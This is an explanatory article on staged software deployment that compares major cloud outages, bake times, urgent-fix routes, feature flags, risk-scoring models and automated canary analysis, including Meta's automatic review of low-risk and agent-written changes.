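Some actions can't be undone by restoring an old copy, such as sending an email, charging a card or giving a stranger access to private records. For these, a team has to limit the number of actions as well as the share of traffic. A program that normally sends 10,000 messages a day could stop at 12,000 until someone approves more. This would limit the harm from a faulty canary even if its alarms never fired. Deletion is easier to make safe, because a program can mark a record as deleted and wait 30 days before removing it for good.

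### Which faults would stages have caught?

The outages differ mainly in how long the fault took to appear after being triggered and in whether anyone was measuring something that would reveal it.

| Outage | What carried the fault or its trigger | Stages that it passed | When the fault appeared | Would stages have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection file | None | At once | Yes |
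| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Quota policy | None for the policy; all for the code | At once after the policy arrived | Yes, if the policy had gone through them |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Routing, settings and code | Canary groups | Early, but only in the quality of answers | Only with better measurements |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Customer settings | Several, about a minute apart | After about five minutes | Yes, with longer waits |
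| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Data file | None | On loading the file | Yes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Control flag | None | At once | Yes |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Windows fix | Worldwide rollout | After more than three months | Not with any practical bake |

These cases strongly support staging settings, data and flags as well as code. In five of the seven, a small first stage and a ten-minute wait would probably have limited the damage to a small share of users. Ten minutes is a minor delay for a quota policy but may be a serious one for a rule that blocks an attack already under way. The fast routes existed for understandable reasons, and the companies that have since added stages to them had to build new systems to do so.

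The cases give much weaker support for lengthening existing bakes. Azure Front Door needed a bake of several minutes instead of one, but an extra day at every stage would not have exposed the Microsoft 365 fault or made Anthropic's measurements more sensitive. Those faults called for testing on the newest hardware above peak load, measuring the harm that users notice, and keeping a way to undo a change months later. Someone at Google needed to deliberately create a policy of the new kind during the first stage, because without one, a bake of any length would not have tested the lines that failed.

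These seven famous outages are a biased sample. A fault that a canary stops in its first ten minutes rarely leads to a public report, so the list contains only failures of staging and cannot show how often stages work. It does suggest that the faults left after a company stages everything are those that appear only under rare conditions. If a company deploys twice as many changes and the same share contain such a fault, these faults accumulate twice as fast, and normal bake times catch few of them.

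## Can the wait be shortened safely?

In the AWS example with four-hour bakes, waiting for a permitted time took 56 of the 100 hours, baking took 29 and installation took 15. The change had also waited for a reviewer before the merge. Companies have found ways to shorten most of these waits, but they usually require more expert attention or increase exposure to a bad change.

### Urgent fixes

AWS has a faster route for rare cases, such as a security fix or a change that helps to end a large outage. The change still goes through every step of the pipeline, but the team shortens the bakes. The team has to review the code, its urgency and its risk with Principal Engineers, who are experts in operating services safely. It also keeps almost all other changes out of the pipeline, so there are few other possible causes if an alarm fires. The team watches the deployment as it happens, which AWS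 developers normally don't do.

In the five-wave example, cutting every bake to ten minutes and ignoring the time windows would get a change to all Regions in about 16.5 hours. Installation would take 15 of those hours because the pipeline would still update one zone at a time. Going much faster would mean giving up the protection of zone-by-zone updates.

A single fix on the fast route adds little risk. Suppose one change in 100 hides a fault that takes hours to appear. In the imaginary service described earlier, such a fault causes the equivalent of 0.06 minutes of full outage if it appears while only the first Region has the new code, and 6 minutes if it appears once every Region has it. Each change on the fast route therefore adds about 0.06 minutes of expected outage, and a security flaw that attackers are already using can easily do more harm than that. But ten such deployments a day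 would add about 13 minutes over 22 working days, nearly a third of the downtime that a 99.9% target allows each month.

AI tools that search code for security flaws could make urgent fixes more common, depending on who else knows about the flaws. If a company's own tool finds a flaw in a private service and there is no sign that anyone is exploiting it, the fix can often take the normal route, and finding the flaw early may prevent an emergency later. This is harder to judge when attackers have similar tools and may have found the same flaw. Companies have less choice about flaws in public software, because once the maintainers publish a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Every company that uses the software then needs the fix at about the same time.

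An urgent fix once a quarter hardly disrupts a deployment pipeline. If urgent fixes came weekly and each occupied the pipeline for a working day, ordinary changes would be blocked for a fifth of working time, and the backlog would then ship in larger batches. Frequent emergencies also create more occasions for a shortcut like the one behind Cloudflare's December 2025 outage.

In early 2018, Microsoft had to update millions of machines quickly to protect Azure against Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Gandalf*). It tuned its automatic monitoring to miss as few problems as possible, accepted more false alarms, and had enough engineers available to investigate all of them. A company can do that for one exceptional rollout, but not for every change.

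### Waiting on purpose before using outside code

Most programs rely on *packages*, pieces of code that other people write and publish, and some teams add a wait before they adopt a new version of one. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a version that steals passwords or keys. To guard against this, a team can set its tools to refuse any version less than, say, seven days old, in the hope that other users or security companies will discover a malicious version first. This wait is similar to a bake, except that the new version runs on other people's machines.

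Staged deployment offers little protection against such packages. A program that copies passwords may not cause errors or slow responses, so the canary looks healthy. The package may also run its malicious code during the build, before the first stage. AWS isolates its builds by running them without network access, which also makes it harder for a package to send data out during the build.

A minimum age delays improvements. AWS upgrades the outside code its services use at least once a week, so a new version waits three and a half days on average if upgrades are weekly. With a minimum age of seven days, it would wait seven to fourteen days. The rollout would then take four or five business days, so an improvement would typically reach all users two weeks or more after publication.

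The same rule delays security fixes, so a team needs an exception for versions that repair a known flaw. Attackers can abuse the exception by describing a malicious version as a security fix, so it is safer to exempt only versions that appear as the repair in an independent list of known flaws. The wait produces evidence only if somebody installs or scans new versions during the first seven days.

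### Moving the wait to a feature flag

With a feature flag, a team can deploy code before the feature is finished. If developers build a new checkout page in ten pieces over three weeks and deploy each piece switched off, most of the code is already on every machine when they finish the last piece. Only that piece still needs its four or five days of staged deployment. The team can then turn the page on for 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone.

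Installing the code early produces little evidence about it. The stages can show that the dormant code doesn't disturb the rest of the program, but nobody uses the checkout page until someone turns on its flag. The wait for requests and for slow faults to appear starts only then.

A feature flag mainly lets a team undo a change faster. In the earlier example, a fault that breaks 20% of requests in a 5% canary for 30 minutes causes as many failed requests as a full outage of 0.3 minutes. If a flag cuts the 30 minutes to three, the team can expose 50% of traffic with the same number of failures, but only if it also notices the fault quickly. If the alarm takes 25 minutes to fire, even an instant rollback saves only the last five minutes.

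Flags also make a program harder to test. Ten independent on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations, more than teams usually test. Once a flag is no longer needed, it leaves an unused path in the code, and removing that path is another change that has to go through the pipeline.

Small experiments behind such switches are a natural place to try removing people from the process. Swerdlow's talk *Prompt to Prod*, published in August 2026, describes how the games platform Roblox tried to let an AI agent take a change from a written request to production with no human intervention. The company chose experiments on its homepage because each reaches only a small group of users. Creating one used to take several weeks. Part of that time was for the experiment to bake, but much of it came from 18 steps that needed a person.

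Many of Roblox's internal tools had no interface that an agent could use, so engineers spent four weeks connecting them. They also had to add safeguards that the homepage lacked, including better tests, staging deployments and automatic rollback. Roblox then stopped requiring human review of these changes and lifted its ban on starting production deployments during certain hours. Only a small subset of Roblox's production changes skips human review. Swerdlow does not say how long a homepage experiment takes now.

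To persuade its compliance staff, Roblox compared AI reviewers with human ones. Developers adopted nearly 70% of the AI reviewer's suggestions and 55% of those from people. This suggests that the AI's comments are useful, but it does not measure how many faults either kind of reviewer misses, which matters more when nobody else will read the code.

### Shorter routes for low-risk changes

A company that can tell which changes are risky can let the others through with less waiting. Meta used this idea to relax its *code freezes*, periods such as the Black Friday shopping weekend when developers may not merge changes. At first, its release engineers decided what to freeze. Later, experts listed sensitive parts of the code, but freezing those files also blocked harmless changes, such as one that only edited a comment. Meta then began to score each change for risk.

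*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to predict which changes would cause a severe incident. Meta's model at the time was a regression, a simple statistical formula, with about a dozen inputs such as the number of files changed, the author's experience with them and earlier incidents linked to them. The researchers also tried language models that read the code itself, and tested all the models on past changes. The table shows the share of severe incidents that Meta would have caught by blocking the changes with the highest risk scores.

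| Share of changes blocked | Random choice | Regression | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The best language model had 13 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. It beat one with 34 billion because the researchers had first trained it on many past code changes. Neither model did better than the regression until they also trained it on examples of changes that had and had not caused incidents.

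The half of the changes that the regression rates as safer still contains 15% of those that cause severe incidents, so a change in the riskier half is about five and a half times as likely to cause one. Meta nevertheless reports that during a major partner event in 2024, it merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on production. By then, the company had found 19 uses for its risk scores.

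The most ambitious of the later uses removes human review for low-risk changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase, while the share of changes that reviewers looked at within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that reviews and merges low-risk changes automatically.

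A change must pass several checks in turn. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. The risk score must then be low enough. Only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify by default. For AI agents doing a well-defined task with a good record, such as removing unused code, the safest 50% can qualify. A language model then reviews the change, and its confidence rating that the change is safe must be at least eight out of ten. Each kind of agent task needs 60 days without an incident before it can enter the system, and has a daily limit. Approved changes from agents wait a little longer before they merge so a person can still object.

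RADAR reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them. These changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate, and developers reversed them a third as often as others. The figures show that Meta's selection of changes works well at a large scale, but not that automatic review is as good as human review, because Meta selected the changes for being harmless. A fair test of the review would send a random part of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

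Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it. A time can't fall by more than 100%, but if they mean that changes with human review took 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. The time changes spent in review fell by 35%.

Amazon's Prime Video blocks all deployments around big live sports matches. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, report that about 5% of Prime Video's changes lead to an incident. They trained a model on 2,980 past changes, 149 of them risky. The model caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky.

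At those rates, the model would flag about 127 of the 2,980 changes and clear the other 96%. About 32 of the cleared changes (1.1%) would be risky, compared with 5% of all changes. Prime Video has not yet tried the model during a live event. The tests also mixed older and newer changes, so the model may have learned from changes made after the ones it was tested on.

Kurup and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the changes directly. It caught about as many of the risky ones, but fewer than one in six of its warnings were correct. The language model was more useful for measuring properties of the code, which a simpler model then used to judge the changes. Code complexity predicted trouble much better than the number of lines changed did.

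Meta's RADAR gets a change into the pipeline sooner, and Prime Video's narrower freeze lets a change start moving sooner, but neither shortens a canary or a bake. A company could go further by giving its safest changes a one-hour bake in the first wave instead of 12 hours. It would then rely on the risk score to identify changes with faults that are slow to appear, and a score trained on all kinds of incidents may be less accurate for those faults than it is overall.

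### Automated judgement during the rollout

After each stage, a person or an automated system has to decide whether the change may continue. At Azure, release managers used to gather evidence from several sources and consult other teams, which slowed rollouts. Microsoft built a system called Gandalf to automate this decision.

Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and nearly half of its *clusters*, groups of machines managed together, received several in one day. When machines start to fail, it is hard to tell which rollout is responsible, if any. Li and colleagues describe a case in which faults appeared on more than 200 clusters around the time of an update. A defect in the hardware's built-in software had caused them, and the same faults had been occurring before the update.

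Gandalf first compares each kind of fault with its normal level. If a fault is unusually common, Gandalf looks for a rollout that matches in time and place, meaning that the faults began after the update and on the machines that received it. It is less likely to attribute the faults to a rollout if they were present before it. Finally, it estimates how many machines, clusters and customers the problem affects and decides whether to stop the rollout.

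A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each update, and a slower one covers 30 days. The fast analysis reaches a decision in about five minutes and the slow one in three hours, according to a blog summary of the research, also called *Gandalf* (2020).

Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in rollouts to the machines that host customers' programs. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one stop in 13 was a false alarm. No bad rollout to these machines caused a high-impact outage in Azure's computing service during that time. For the services that manage the machines, Gandalf missed two problems and raised two false alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments.

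These results show that software can replace a slow human decision, but not that it can find a fault before the fault has any effect. Most of the catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour, but Li and colleagues describe one that took more than 32 hours, and another that crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after an update. Microsoft says the analyses run every five minutes, yet some problems appear only several days after deployment.

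*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports more recent results from CloudKitchens, which handles food orders for delivery. Bad deployments once triggered well over 75% of the company's outages. It split its service across three regions and deployed to them 60 minutes apart, but the first region had a third of the traffic, and many faults went unnoticed until they had reached the last region. The company then built an automatic canary system, which blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, about 12 a day.

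The system caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while canary releases grew by 28%. The catch per release therefore rose by about 42%. Dauginis and Chen credit several improvements:

- **Smaller canaries.** A service with two machines used to add one for the canary and one for the control, so the new version received a quarter of the traffic. The company now sets the canary's share of traffic separately from the number of machines.
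- **Checks on whole orders.** In some past outages, a change to the data format had made the canary look healthier than the control, because only the new version could read the new data. Following an order through all the services exposes this kind of fault.
- **A test for small samples.** The system now uses *Fisher's exact test* to compare failure rates. If six of 50 canary requests fail and none of 50 control requests do, the test asks how often six failures would all land in one group by chance. The answer is about 2.7%, so 100 requests are enough to raise suspicion.

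A language model labels most past releases as correctly blocked, wrongly blocked or wrongly passed, and people label a random sample to check it. Dauginis and Chen do not publish the resulting error rates, so some of the 1,100 blocked releases may have been good. Roblox (2025) reports that automated canary analysis stopped hundreds of bugs in its first six months, but it also gives no false-alarm rate.

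These systems decide using statistical tests and fixed rules. An AI agent could go further by reading logs, finding the cause and choosing a repair, but there is much less published evidence for this. Swerdlow lists an agent's ability to roll back a faulty change among the conditions for automating a workflow at Roblox, but gives no figures on how well this works. GuardedAct, the system that checks AI-proposed repairs, used only 50 past incidents. Meta wants agents to write changes that reduce risk, but describes this as a future step.

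Agents could save the most time on unclear warnings. At CloudKitchens, checks that engineers do not yet fully trust page a person, who decides whether the problem is real. If a person takes 20 minutes to decide and an agent takes one, using the agent would reduce the harm from a bad release and let a good one proceed sooner. But some rollbacks do damage, so engineers need to know in advance which changes an agent can safely reverse.

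### Better evidence before release

Teams can gather some of the evidence that normally comes from production before a change gets there. Some AWS pipelines run a short load test before production to check that a change still performs well at realistic traffic. Some also have a stage called zeta, where the new version of each service calls only production versions of the others. This catches changes that depend on another change that has not reached production yet.

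Recorded traffic can also make some slow faults appear sooner. If the server in the earlier memory-leak example leaks a little with each request, replaying recorded requests at six times the normal rate will make it run out of memory in three hours and 20 minutes instead of 20 hours. Replay does not speed up a leak caused by a timer, and it can't exercise features added after the recording.

AI features need another kind of evidence, because a new prompt or model can give worse answers without any technical failure. An *offline evaluation* runs the feature on a fixed set of sample prompts, often with another language model grading the answers. According to Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a November 2026 article from Spotify, this takes hours, while a live comparison on real users often takes days or weeks.

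Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that to ship on an evaluation alone, a team needs more than a grader that agrees with human judges. It needs to know whether past changes that improved the evaluation score also improved what users did. With enough past changes of the same kind, the team can calculate the probability that a new change with a given score will harm users.

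The paper's worked example is an imaginary customer-support agent with 200 past changes. The team accepts a 10% chance of a wrong decision. It releases any change that raises the evaluation score by at least 2.94 percentage points, drops any that lowers it by at least 3.02, and tests the rest live. Under this rule, the team releases 14% of changes without a live test, drops 6% and tests the other 80%. If a live test takes two weeks, the average wait falls from 14 days to a little over 11.

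The rule can be unreliable if noise in the past results hides a real connection. In the example, the evaluation explains 60% of the variation in user outcomes, but a simple calculation would suggest 24%. A biased grader can also make the rule unreliable. If the grader is three percentage points worse at recognising good answers from the new version, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25 points. Using more sample prompts does not correct that error.

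The third problem is that a team using the rule no longer sees how users respond to the changes it releases without a test, so it cannot tell if the connection between scores and outcomes weakens. Schultzberg recommends still running live tests on a random share of those changes.

Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 real headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model graded how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live tests had measured clicks. The grades were so weakly related to clicks that a headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip its live test, so all 183 experiments still needed one. Grading headlines on something closer to clicks than clarity might have worked better. Even then, evaluating answers would not reveal a memory leak in a new version, so the code would still need its canary.

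### Waits for people and waits for evidence

AWS's time windows exist because a failed deployment may need manual repair. If software could do those repairs reliably, the pipeline could run at any hour, and the 100-hour rollout would take 44 hours with the same bake times. Review queues, approvals, fixed release days and blanket freezes also make changes wait for people. AI can greatly shorten these waits if the automatic review or repair is good enough to replace the person.

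The 29 hours of baking produce evidence about the change, and one way to shorten them is to detect smaller signals. If a monitoring system detects a memory leak only when memory use differs by 1.6 GB, it takes 40 hours to detect a leak of 40 MB an hour. A system that can detect a 200 MB difference takes five hours, but a more sensitive system will also raise more false alarms.

The other way to shorten the wait is to expose more users sooner. This works well for a fault that breaks a steady share of requests. If a 1% canary needs 40 minutes to collect enough requests, a 10% canary needs four. About the same number of requests fail before detection in both cases. During the rollback, however, ten times as many requests fail with the larger canary, so the team needs to be able to roll back quickly.

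A larger canary does not help with slow faults such as the 20-hour memory leak. Neither approach would have exposed the Microsoft 365 fault during a normal bake, because the fault had no visible effect until an unusual combination of conditions arose. An AI tool might help engineers guess which conditions to create in a test, but if they guess wrong, the fault stays hidden until the conditions that trigger it occur in production.
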